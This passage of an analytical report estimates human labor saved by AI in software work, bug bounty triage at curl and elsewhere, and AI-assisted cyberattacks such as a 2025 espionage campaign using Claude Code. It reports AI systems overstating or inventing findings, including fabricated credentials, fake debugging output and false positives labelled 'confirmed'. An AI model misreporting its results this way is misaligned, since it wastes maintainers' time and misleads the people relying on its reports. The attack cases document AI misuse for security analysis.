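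A single task like that can outweigh all the others. A developer might have nine 2-hour tasks, on which AI saves 4%, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to 2 hours. AI would save this developer 49% of their hours, but the trial would measure 4% if they withheld the long task. The 20 hours is the developer's guess, and the first trial showed that such guesses can be badly wrong, but it is fairly clear that withholding these tasks makes the measured savings too low. METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound and thinks that developers in early 2026 were faster with AI than a year before.

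Two other problems would affect any attempt to time work with agents, and a simple comparison of times would miss both. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Others said the finished work differed in quality, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote.

The newest trial avoids task selection by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, participants had eight hours of active human time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. The researchers randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speedup.

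This saves 3.6 hours compared with using an older model. Nobody did the task without AI, so the pilot can't show how much human labor either model replaces. Multiplying the 1.8 by the 6% from the earlier trial wouldn't work either, because running time is easy to measure and most software issues have no such score. The pilot shows that an estimate of time saved can become outdated within months.

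### Novices with chatbots, then agents alone

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which AISI commissioned from RAND, reports the largest trial with people in offensive security. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and others with technical training, attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish. Half could use AI, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without it. Participants had eight hours.

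AI's effects on completion were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, completion rates were 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, which suggests that AI helped them get started more than it helped them finish. Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those participants had to follow up at least three times, which used up their time.

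Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Even if these differences are not due to chance, they measure labor savings poorly because they leave out everyone who failed. Suppose that 10 of 100 novices finish without AI, in 4.4 hours each, and 28 of 100 finish with it, in 2 hours each, while the rest work the full eight hours without finishing. Finishers are 2.2 times faster with AI, but the labor per completed challenge falls by a factor of 3.4, from 76 hours to 23. The completion rate affects this figure more than finishers' speed does, because failed attempts take up most of the hours in both groups.

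RAND's companion study made that result outdated within months. Researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and solving all of them cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the only human help was minimal oversight to get around processes that had hung.

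RAND's conclusion that novices can now do the same is plausible, but the researchers ran the agents themselves and did not recruit a new group of novices to try it. Besides the age of the models, the two studies differ in how much the person has to do. A person with a chatbot has to understand its advice, type the commands and work out what went wrong, whereas an agent does these things itself, so part of the improvement comes from no longer relying on the novice for these steps. In at least one case, a model also saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target.

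The companion study doesn't show how many skilled hours the agent replaced. Almost none of the participants finished the harder attacks within eight hours, so their times are only a lower limit on how long they would have needed, and they might never have succeeded. Estimating the skilled hours would require timing experts on the same challenges. The agent's perfect record also shouldn't be extended to longer attacks, because Opus 4.6 never completed AISI's 32-step attack on a corporate network.

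### What the clocks left out

| Trial | Human time counted | What decided whether the work was good | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Professionals' hours, but no supervision or triage of agents | Researchers and IT staff | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and others |
| Becker and colleagues, first trial | All of the developer's time, but not the code reviewer's | Usually another developer | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet |
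| METR, pilot | Active time, including work with the AI | The script's running time | Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Participants' time, up to eight hours | Solving the challenge | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and others |
| RAND, companion study | None | Solving the challenge | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |

The developer trials come closest to measuring net labor saved. Their measured times include prompting, reading, retrying and fixing, as well as any work developers did by hand after giving up on the AI. Because the total already includes retries, calculating the labor saved doesn't require assuming that attempts are independent. But the trials don't produce a per-attempt success rate, so their results can't be adjusted for a model that fails less often.

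ARTEMIS could also retry without limit within a run, but each version had only one scored run. If the two versions were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 6 and 9 valid reports out of 11 about a third of the time. The difference between the agents and the professionals is much too large to be due to chance.

None of these trials looked for mistakes that the final check had missed. Lijo argues that a trial should have someone audit the finished work from both groups without knowing who used AI. His example is an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants worked on a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right.

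AI saved 11.5 minutes per task but led to 24.5 more wrong answers per 100 tasks. It therefore saved time overall only if dealing with a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes (11.5/0.245), which is longer than the whole task took without AI. The trial used GPT-4, which is long out of date, but the same calculation works for any trial that measures both time and errors. It isn't possible for the METR trials because nobody counted the errors that remained after code review.

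All the 2025 trials would probably show better results for AI if they were repeated with newer models. But the newer models' work still needs review, at least in office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

A current model run on the university network would not face the same penetration-testing task as the ten professionals, because the university fixed the vulnerabilities before Lin and colleagues published. The researchers plan to build replicas of such networks that others can test repeatedly. Until such replicas exist, the 55% and 82% describe only two 2025 systems, and a labor estimate for a newer agent needs its own share of valid findings and its own triage times.

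## Records of vulnerability reporting programs

Software makers that accept vulnerability reports from the public receive far more AI findings than any trial produces, and some publish how many turned out to be real. Many run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who privately report a security flaw. Reports usually arrive through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. The software maker's security team triages each report and, if the flaw is real, writes a fix. The team then publishes an advisory with a CVE number, the public identifier of a known vulnerability. The program pays the sender only if the team confirms the flaw.

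### Who pays for a wrong report

A wrong report earns the sender nothing, but the recipient still has to spend time disproving it. This mattered less when senders also had to spend hours on each report. The longest public record comes from curl, a free data-transfer program with up to 30 billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimated in a talk that about one report in six used to describe a real vulnerability, but only one in 20 or 30 did by early 2026 (recounted in Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

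curl paid $500 for a low-severity flaw. Suppose a sender needs ten minutes per report with AI (an invented figure) and has a 1-in-25 chance of collecting $500. The average report then earns $20, which works out at $120 an hour. Careless senders surely have worse odds than the average, but even 1 in 250 would pay $12 an hour.

The recipients spend much longer. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that three or four of the seven people on curl's security team worked on each report, perhaps for 30 minutes each and sometimes for up to three hours. That comes to 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report. Some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for curl, so a single bad report could take up all of that time.

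A false claim that the sender of a vulnerability report didn't check is an escaped error, so the labor total should include the recipient's hours. Counting only the sender's hours would show AI saving nearly all the labor of writing the report.

False reports that look right take the most time to check. In May 2025, someone sent curl a report of a supposed new attack on HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic, with a proof of concept and the output of a debugging session. The function named in the report did not exist in curl, and the debugging session was fake. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on it.

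Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, makes the same point from the platform side. He helped build Bugcrowd, whose triage queues were designed never to reject a real vulnerability, because doing so leaves the bug in place and may drive away the researcher who found it, while a false positive takes an hour of a skilled person's time. Reviewers therefore give every plausible report the benefit of the doubt. Ellis still thinks the principle is right, but says it worked only while plausible but wrong reports were rare.

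### curl from 2025 to October 2026

curl began paying bounties in 2019. By July 2025 the program had produced 81 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $90,000. But only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, and about 20% were AI slop, the maintainers' term for worthless machine-written reports. The team suspected AI in many of the other bad ones. Reports were arriving at about two a week, with eight in one week in July.

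Stenberg's first remedies did not work well enough. He added a form that asked senders to declare their use of AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. He banned senders, but they could open a new account the next day. He also shamed senders publicly, which helped to some degree.

At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports and moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. In early February, Stenberg thought that ending the bounty might not make much difference. Three weeks later, *curl security moves again* (2026) reported that the flow of reports had "dried out substantially", although he could not tell whether this was because of the end of the bounty or the move to GitHub. GitHub lacked functions the team needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports, so curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards. Stenberg (2026),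 in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*, noted that no reporter had since questioned the lack of a reward.

Reports were much better from March onward. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post from April, describes AI slop as no longer a problem. Between 15% and 16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, about the same as in 2024, and a larger share than before identified at least an ordinary bug. Almost every report showed signs of AI use, and volume was about double the 2025 rate. A weekly tally by Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* is consistent with this account, with seven new reports and one confirmed vulnerability.

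By late May, reports were arriving at more than one per day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that he spent almost all his days on the reports and that his wife had, for the first time, said she was concerned about his hours. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, projected more than 70 CVEs for the year, nearly as many vulnerabilities as the bounty had uncovered in six years.

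The maintainers then took July off from vulnerability reports. They had announced the closure in *curl summer of bliss* (2026), exempting customers with paid support contracts and delaying the next release by two weeks. One report reached Stenberg's private email address, and he ignored it. According to *What the bliss taught us* (2026), the maintainers felt relief within days and went back to reviewing features and improving documentation. There was no emergency, but Stenberg could not yet say whether attackers had gained from the month. He expected a backlog with more duplicates than usual.

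The high volume of reports continued into the autumn. On October 26, curl began asking senders to file all flaws of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub and to keep only the more serious ones private. According to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, the post that explains the change, each report will take no less work, but the maintainers hope outsiders will do some of it, for example by commenting on severity or checking fixes. The drawback is that attackers will know about these flaws for slightly longer before users patch them.

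### Forty-five claims, five vulnerabilities

The best-documented batch of AI findings reached curl on November 5, after the project enrolled in OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans important open-source code for security flaws. An automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity. Each had its own report and a reproducer (a script or program that triggers the problem), and many had a suggested patch.

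*curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the maintainers confirmed five vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 findings as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The last finding reported a vulnerability that did not exist, and its suggested patch would have introduced it.

The valid share of this batch depends on what counts as valid. Of the 45 vulnerabilities the email claimed, 5 (11%) were vulnerabilities and 41 (91%) were real problems of some kind. The 11% figure measures the accuracy of the email's claim, but the 91% figure is a fairer measure of how well the scanner finds bugs, because most of its mistakes were about severity.

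The scanner's findings were somewhat less likely to be vulnerabilities than other reports from earlier in 2026, but much more likely to be real problems. On average, about 15% of the other reports described a vulnerability, 43% described a plain bug, and 42% described neither. Of the scanner's findings, 9% were neither. The comparison is a little unfair to the scanner because curl had recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities, so some of the 36 bugs might have received a CVE a year earlier.

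Two smaller batches had gone the same way.

| Batch | Issues reported | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Share | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos scan, May | 5 | 1 | 20% | 1 bug, 3 false positives |
| Trail of Bits, June | 22 | 1 | 5% | Bugs, unclear documentation, a few false positives |
| OSS-Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 11% | 36 bugs, 3 non-bugs, 1 wrong |

The Mythos report listed five findings as "confirmed", and according to the report's notes, the model had rechecked every candidate in the source code. Stenberg wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that curl's security team needed "a number of hours" to reduce the five to one. The three false positives described behavior that curl's documentation already warns about. Rereading the code could not expose that mistake, because the code does behave that way. The same report listed about twenty other bugs with hardly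 any false positives, so the model was much more reliable when it didn't claim a security problem.

The June batch came from an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, who spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI, presumably using OpenAI's models.

Counting findings, as a valid share does, also gives them all equal weight. In September, an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine, though only under unlikely conditions. curl's team confirmed it within hours, rated its severity high, and moved the next release up by two weeks, as *A UAF turned RCE* describes. curl had published only two other flaws of that severity since 2021. This finding probably matters more than all five confirmed in November.

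### Triage time per confirmed vulnerability

If a team spends R hours reviewing each report and a share v of reports is valid, it spends R/v hours of review for every vulnerability it confirms. With Stenberg's range of 1.5 to 12 hours per report and a valid share of 5%, that is 30 to 240 hours.

For illustration, the table below assumes 3.5 hours per report, as if three or four people each spent an hour on it. The last row adds ten hours, also an illustrative figure, to fix and announce each confirmed vulnerability.

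| | First half of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 2 | 7 |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | 5% | 15.5% |
| Review hours per confirmed vulnerability | 70 | 23 |
| Review hours per week | 7 | 24.5 |
| Hours per week including fixes | 8 | 35 |

Each confirmed vulnerability takes a third as much review as before, but the team's weekly load more than triples. Both results hold for any review time per report, provided it stayed the same, though the exact increase in load depends on how long reviews and fixes take. A constant review time is the assumption most likely to be wrong, because Stenberg gave his range in July 2025, when he was complaining about nonsense reports, and a detailed report of a subtle flaw could well take longer to review.

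At 3.5 hours each, the 45 claims from OSS-Scanner would take about 158 hours to triage. That works out to 32 hours per confirmed vulnerability, or 3.8 hours per real problem.

Counting bugs as well as vulnerabilities can change the sign of a labor estimate. Suppose an expert would need ten hours to find each of these problems. If only vulnerabilities count, the scanner replaced 50 hours of expert work, and subtracting 158 hours of triage leaves a net loss of 108 hours. Including bugs raises the work replaced to 410 hours and turns the loss into a net saving of 252 hours.

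But reports from people need triage too. At the old rate of one in six, five confirmed vulnerabilities would have taken 30 reports and 105 hours of review. The scanner added only 53 hours to that, roughly cancelling the 50 hours it saved on the narrow count.

### Why better reports can mean more work

Volume is the main reason. Even if each report is three times as likely to be right, the load still grows when four times as many arrive. Ellis relays larger-scale figures from Microsoft, which Joe Miller gave in a conference talk about running the company's queue. Submissions had grown tenfold to about 10,000 a month, and an engineer needed at least an hour to establish that a reported issue did not exist. The share of submissions with nothing to fix had fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%.

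That leaves 2,400 reports a month with nothing to fix, and checking them takes at least 2,400 hours, the full working time of 15 engineers. If 42% of the earlier 1,000 reports a month had nothing to fix, checking those would have taken about 420 hours. On that assumption, the hours spent checking such reports grew almost sixfold even though their share of all reports nearly halved.

Longer reports take more time to review. AI-written reports to curl now run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves, even when the flaw is simple. Stenberg asks senders to start with a short paragraph in their own words, partly because someone who can't write one probably doesn't understand the problem.

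A bug's severity is harder to settle than its existence. Models try unusual combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens, and they tend to call the result a vulnerability even if no real application would do the same. Human reporters also misjudge which bugs are vulnerabilities. The curl project would like to dismiss more of these cases, but the CVE program has an appeals process, and if the project refuses to assign a CVE number to a true vulnerability, someone else can assign one.

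A valid report also creates work that a false one doesn't. After verifying the claim, Stenberg has to write a patch, find out when the bug entered the code, write the advisory, and discuss all of it with the reporter and the team. Very few reporters contribute a fix. Some of the patches that came with the November batch were almost exactly right, but most of the fixes took human effort, and 11 of the reported bugs were still open when he described the results. Publishing a fix brings in further reports, because other researchers immediately use their own models to look for similar mistakes in nearby code.

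Microsoft had the same problem with findings nobody disputed. ProPublica obtained internal documents showing that Mythos had found hundreds of flaws in popular products and that Microsoft had rated them critical or important. Most were still unpatched in mid-May 2026.

Fixing flaws is useful work that a team would have to do no matter who found them, so it shouldn't count against the AI the way a false positive does. But fixing takes time, so an AI system can save a great deal of labor in finding flaws while the people who maintain the software work longer hours than before.

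### How typical is curl?

curl is an unusual test of an AI's ability to find flaws. Its code has been through decades of testing, and AI tools had already prompted between two and three hundred fixes in the eight to ten months before the Mythos scan. The flaws that remain are hard to find, which may help explain why the confirmed share is so far below the 55% and 82% that ARTEMIS reached on a university network.

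Stenberg has written that programs comparable to curl's stayed flat through 2025, so curl's drop to 5% was probably not typical. But after he began complaining publicly, many projects told him they had the same trouble. A listener at his talk said such reports had risen 600% at a project that had never offered a bounty.

There is more agreement about 2026. When Stenberg asked on Mastodon, people from more than twenty projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, confirmed that they were getting more reports of higher quality. He calls the poll unscientific, and projects with nothing to complain about were less likely to answer.

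On October 1, 2026, half a year after invalid reports had all but disappeared at curl, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty program, which covers software such as the programming language Go. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", in a statement quoted by Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. According to Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, the program paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw, and Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain. The company plans an update in the first quarter of 2027. Its statement gives no counts, so "vast majority" can't be compared with curl's percentages.

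In August, Apple capped the number of reports a researcher can submit, a change it confirmed to the Financial Times (Chris, 2026, *Apple begrenzt Bugreports*). Apple reasoned that AI tools help find real flaws faster but also produce many false or poorly supported reports, and that a person still has to check each one. *Apple a plafonné le nombre de rapports de bogues* adds that the rules include a 30-day suspension period.

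Smaller programs have made similar decisions. MakePlans, a small company, closed its bug bounty because of reports from automated scanners and AI. The company complained in its notice, *Bug bounty*, that many senders did not understand their own findings and ignored follow-up questions. The Internet Bug Bounty, which funds rewards for open-source projects, paused its payouts in the spring. HackerOne said in a statement, quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, that people were finding vulnerabilities faster than open-source projects could fix them. This explanation is closer to curl's complaint in 2026 than to Google's.

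Google, Apple and MakePlans mainly describe being overloaded by false reports, while curl and HackerOne describe valid reports arriving faster than people can handle them. No single figure for the share of valid reports fits all of these programs, so an estimate for any one of them needs its own recent figure.

### Remedies and their results

Invalid reports to curl nearly vanished within weeks after it stopped paying rewards, but curl also changed platforms twice in that time. Better models probably explain much of the improvement, since other projects saw the same rise in quality without having just ended a bounty. Google was still paying when invalid reports overwhelmed its program, which fits the idea that money attracts them. But removing rewards did not reduce curl's total load for long, since the volume of reports doubled with no money on offer. Node.js, a widely used platform for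 web applications, also stopped paying for reports after losing Internet Bug Bounty funding, though it still accepts and triages them.

Google kept paying rewards through its Android and Chrome programs but changed what it wants in a report. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes the company as preferring concise reports that contain only a reproducer and the files needed to validate the issue. Some individual payouts fell, but Google expected its total rewards in 2026 to exceed the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025.

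The argument for requiring a reproducer is that the recipient needs one to confirm the flaw and later to test the fix, so a sender who leaves it out passes on the work of making it, as Stenberg explains in *Do excellent vulnerability reports*. With AI, the sender can make one with only a prompt or two. Requiring a reproducer that runs would also have exposed the fake HTTP/3 attack within minutes.

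Requiring stronger proof has so far achieved less than the argument for it suggests. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Google's open-source program began to demand such proof for some classes of project. Examples were a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, or a patch that the project had already merged. Six months later the program stopped taking product vulnerabilities. At curl, the November findings came with reproducers, but 80% of the findings were ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. Running a reproducer can prove that the software misbehaves, but a person has to decide whether the misbehavior threatens anyone.

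Automated triage would target the largest part of the labor, the skilled hour spent on each plausible report. The published results are encouraging but mostly concern finding flaws rather than triaging reports. Microsoft built a scanner in which more than 100 AI agents search for flaws, debate them and try to prove that they are exploitable. It found all 21 vulnerabilities planted in a private test driver, with no false positives. It also found 96% of the flaws confirmed over five years in one Windows component and 100% in another.

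Those tests show that a system can filter its own findings well, but not how well it would judge thousands of reports from strangers, some of them written to deceive. The share of flaws it recovers in old code also does not measure how many false alarms it raises there. Microsoft's rate of reports with nothing to fix fell from 42% to 24%, but the figures Ellis relays do not separate the effect of better triage from that of better submissions.

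Limits on how many reports a program accepts are certain to save time but can shut out real flaws, as Apple's cap did almost at once. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) reports that Bynario, an Italian security startup, used GPT-5.5 to find more than 50 potential vulnerabilities in macOS within three weeks. One of them could give an attacker full control of a Mac and had an estimated black-market value of $100,000 to $200,000, but Apple's system blocked the report because Bynario had reached its limit. Ellis accepts such limits as a temporary measure but considers them the wrong long-term answer, because a flaw exists whether or not anyone has time to read the report. He would rather improve reports before they are sent, through education and better tools for researchers.

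Of these measures, curl's July closure had the clearest effect on hours, cutting review time to almost nothing for the month. It is less clear how much of that work moved to August.

### What the records leave out

These records are good evidence of recipients' workload, but most of that evidence is counts of reports. The figures for hours, such as Stenberg's 2025 range and Microsoft's "at least an hour", are rough estimates by people who were tired of the work. Logging review time and verdicts for a random sample of a program's reports would improve labor estimates more than another year of counts.

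The recipient of each report judges it and has a reason to reject borderline claims. The curl project says it now rejects them more often. Because of its October change, anyone can read the 45 November reports and check or dispute the assessments.

The records almost never show how many hours senders spent on their reports. The Trail of Bits batch is an exception, because one engineer is known to have spent a working week on it. Taken at face value, that is about 40 hours for one confirmed vulnerability and some smaller fixes, not counting any time curl's maintainers spent. For nearly every other report, outsiders don't know whether the sender typed one prompt or spent a month building tools and discarding bad leads.

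For the same reason, the share of reports that curl confirms is not a per-attempt success rate. A careful researcher might run a model 1,000 times, discard 990 results and submit ten, of which five are real. Half of the submitted reports would be valid, but the model would have succeeded on only 0.5% of attempts if none of the discarded results was real. If the researcher had submitted all 1,000 results, the valid share would have been 0.5% too. Duplicates also distort the count, because ten people who find the same flaw with similar tools send ten reports.

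The records also omit flaws that nobody reports. Some researchers give up when they run into a cap or a closed program, and others may sell what they find. Attackers who keep a working flaw for later use don't report it, so we can't use these records to measure how often AI succeeds for attackers or how much of their labor it saves.

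## Attack cases and models of attacker effort

Attackers also have to check an AI system's work, but they can often do so just by trying the result. An attacker can test a stolen password by logging in and move on if it fails, whereas a software maintainer has to triage every report. The same model with the same per-attempt success rate may therefore save an attacker more labor than it saves a defender.

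This advantage is largest for gaining access, since a person usually has to judge whether a stolen file is valuable or whether the victim will pay. Attackers also waste effort on targets that yield nothing, and a failed attempt may alert the target.

### Which attacks are worth a person's time

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argued that false positives limit which attacks pay. For an attacker, a false positive is a target that takes effort to attack and yields nothing. Suppose a share d of targets is "viable", meaning that attacking one brings a net gain G. Attacking any other target loses C, the cost of the attack. The average return from attacking everyone is dG − (1 − d)C per target, which is positive only if

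d > C/(G + C).

If 1% of targets are viable, the net gain from a success has to be more than 99 times the cost of an attack.

Attackers can improve on this by choosing likely targets, but imperfectly. In one of Herley's examples, G is nine times C, and an attacker shown one viable and one non-viable target can tell which is which 90% of the time. The table shows the most profitable strategy.

| | 10% of targets viable | 1% of targets viable |
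|---|---|---|
| Viable targets attacked | 81.8% | 34% |
| Non-viable targets attacked | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Share of attacks that succeed | 33% | 21% |
| Successful attacks per 10,000 targets | 818 | 34 |

If there are a tenth as many viable targets, the attacker finds only a twenty-fourth as many victims, because he has to skip most of the viable targets to avoid false positives.

Herley's "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" explains why scammers tell an absurd story about West African riches. Sending a scam email takes almost no effort, but every reply starts a long correspondence. The story puts off people who would have backed out later, so the scammer spends time mainly on those likely to pay.

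Herley's argument is theoretical, and his data on scam emails show only that 51% of those in one online catalog mentioned Nigeria. A flyingpenguin post with the same title as his paper, *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, cites earlier linguistic research in which the victims were mainly well-educated professionals, such as professors, doctors and bankers. That fits poorly with Herley's description of the ideal target as the most gullible recipient. But educated people can be gullible too, and the inequality doesn't depend on who the victims are.

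AI lowers C, the cost of each attack. If a successful attack brings in $2,000 and each attack costs $20, at least 1% of targets must be viable for the attacker to break even. At $2 per attack, 0.1% is enough. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, also concludes that cheaper attacks make previously marginal targets worthwhile. But C includes human time. If someone paid $40 an hour still spends 15 minutes on each target, C can't fall below $10, and the threshold stays at 0.5% or higher even if the AI is free.

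Herley suggests exploiting this by planting decoys, which look like viable targets but yield nothing. Decoys would also weaken the attacker's automatic checks, because a login to a decoy works like any other and somebody has to notice that there is nothing worth taking.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of an attack run largely by AI. In September 2025, the company detected a group that it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

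Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that the human operators contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. The operators chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the final selection of data to take.

The report gives times for two examples. Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. Extracting and sorting a database took Claude 2 to 6 hours and the operator 5 to 20 minutes.

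These figures can't be converted directly into labor saved. Claude's running time is not the time a skilled person would have needed. The 80% to 90% may not be a share of hours either, because Anthropic based it on the pace of operations, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. If it describes hours of human-equivalent work, Claude would have replaced four to nine hours of other people's work for each hour the operators worked, before subtracting the time spent building the attack framework.

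During the campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to validate every claimed result. Claude claimed to have credentials that didn't work, which an attacker could easily discover by trying them. It also presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. This error is harder to catch because opening the file doesn't reveal it, so a person has to know or find out that the information is public.

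Claude first sorted the stolen data by intelligence value, and a person then approved the final selection. Automated sorting saves a great deal of reading, but a reviewer who checks only the top-ranked files will miss any valuable file the model ranked too low.

The approvals probably took little time. If an operator spent the full 10 minutes on each of 30 targets and five intrusions succeeded (a guess at "a handful"), the total would be five hours, or one hour per successful intrusion. Validation and setup would add to this, but Anthropic gives no times for either.

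Outside experts questioned how autonomous the campaign was. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen called it "a hybrid model", with AI coordinating the work under human direction. Another expert said Anthropic might have overstated the autonomy but found several details credible, including the need to correct invented findings. A log of the operators' hours would settle most of this disagreement, but Anthropic could see only their use of Claude.

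### Cases from 2026

Reports on later cases include more detail about failures. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how one person or a small group broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18. The attacker had limited technical skills and got in through exposed management interfaces and weak passwords.

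Beyond those easy routes, the attacker mostly failed. AWS found the attacker's notes, which record repeated failures against patched services and closed ports and describe one victim's key systems as "well-protected". The attacker couldn't fix failed exploits or adapt when conditions differed from the AI's plan, and moved on to easier targets.

Herley's model predicts this behavior when attempts take little effort but persistence takes skilled time. The behavior is also why we can't estimate the labor by multiplying the 600 break-ins by the hours an expert would need for a difficult intrusion. AWS judged that the campaign would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team. That judgment is about gross labor, since nobody knows how many devices the attacker tried or how long the attacker worked.

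A case in Mexico left a better record of human input. According to Check Point Research, a single operator compromised nine government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Materials recovered from the attacker's servers show 1,088 prompts, which led AI to execute 5,317 commands across 34 sessions.

That is about 120 prompts per agency. If writing each prompt and reading the response took two to five minutes, the operator spent 36 to 91 hours in total, or 4 to 10 hours per agency. The time per prompt is a guess, and the estimate leaves out work done without the AI, such as going through the stolen records.

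If each prompt counts as one human action and each command as one AI action, the AI performed 83% of the actions. This share is within the range Anthropic gave for the espionage campaign, but it would be the same whether the operator spent ten seconds or ten minutes on each prompt, so shares of activity are a poor substitute for measuring hours.

Anthropic's 2026 report gives target counts for two cases. In the spring, one French-speaking hacktivist tracked 42 targets, mainly European political parties, media organizations and think tanks, and gained internal access to at least 14. In the other, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. The attacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed.

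The Russian-speaking attacker's system re-tested findings for working access before adding them to its report. A maintainer judging severity has no such easy check. People still chose the targets, decided how to make money from the results and reviewed what the AI produced. In another operation, run by Chinese-speaking hackers, vulnerability research continued while the operators were away, but they still spent time on development, reading the system's output and hands-on intrusions.

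| Case | Targets | Successes | Human effort recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | About 30 organizations | A handful | 10–20% of total effort; minutes for two examples |
| Network devices, early 2026 | Unknown | More than 600 devices | None |
| Mexican agencies, 2025–26 | Unknown | 9 agencies | 1,088 prompts |
| European political targets, 2026 | 42 organizations | At least 14 | None |

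The hacktivist succeeded against 14 of 42 targets, but that 33% is a success rate per target, not per attempt, because the hacktivist may have tried some targets dozens of times and others once. The cases are also not a fair sample, because Anthropic selected the most notable ones and investigators are more likely to find operations that do damage. Newer models might do better, since none of the cyber cases in the 2026 report involved Claude Fable or Mythos.

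### People fail too

Attackers without AI also spend time on attacks that fail, so a fair comparison has to count those hours. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, built to estimate how much AI adds to the damage. Each model combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the harm per successful attack. The team first estimated these values for attackers without useful AI, then had experts and language models estimate how AI would change them.

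Their worked example is a ransomware group of about ten people that attacks small and medium-sized companies. The researchers assume that a complete, successful attack takes 10 person-days. Half of all attacks fail after one day, a quarter fail after five, and a quarter take the full ten days and may succeed. The average effort per attempt is

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.25 person-days.

Even if every ten-day attack succeeds, only one attempt in four succeeds overall. Attempts average 4.25 person-days, so each success takes 4.25/0.25 = 17 person-days, including seven spent on failures. An analyst who credits an AI system with 10 days for each successful attack would therefore understate the human labor it replaces, provided that the AI's own failures are counted too.

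Seventeen days is a minimum. The same model includes success rates for individual steps of an attack without AI: 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining higher privileges, 65% for moving through the network and 80% for the final disruption. An attack must succeed at every step, so the overall success rate is the product of these rates, or 11%. At 4.25 days per attempt, that is about 39 person-days per successful attack. Only about 30% of victims then pay, which raises the figure to roughly 130 person-days per ransom paid.

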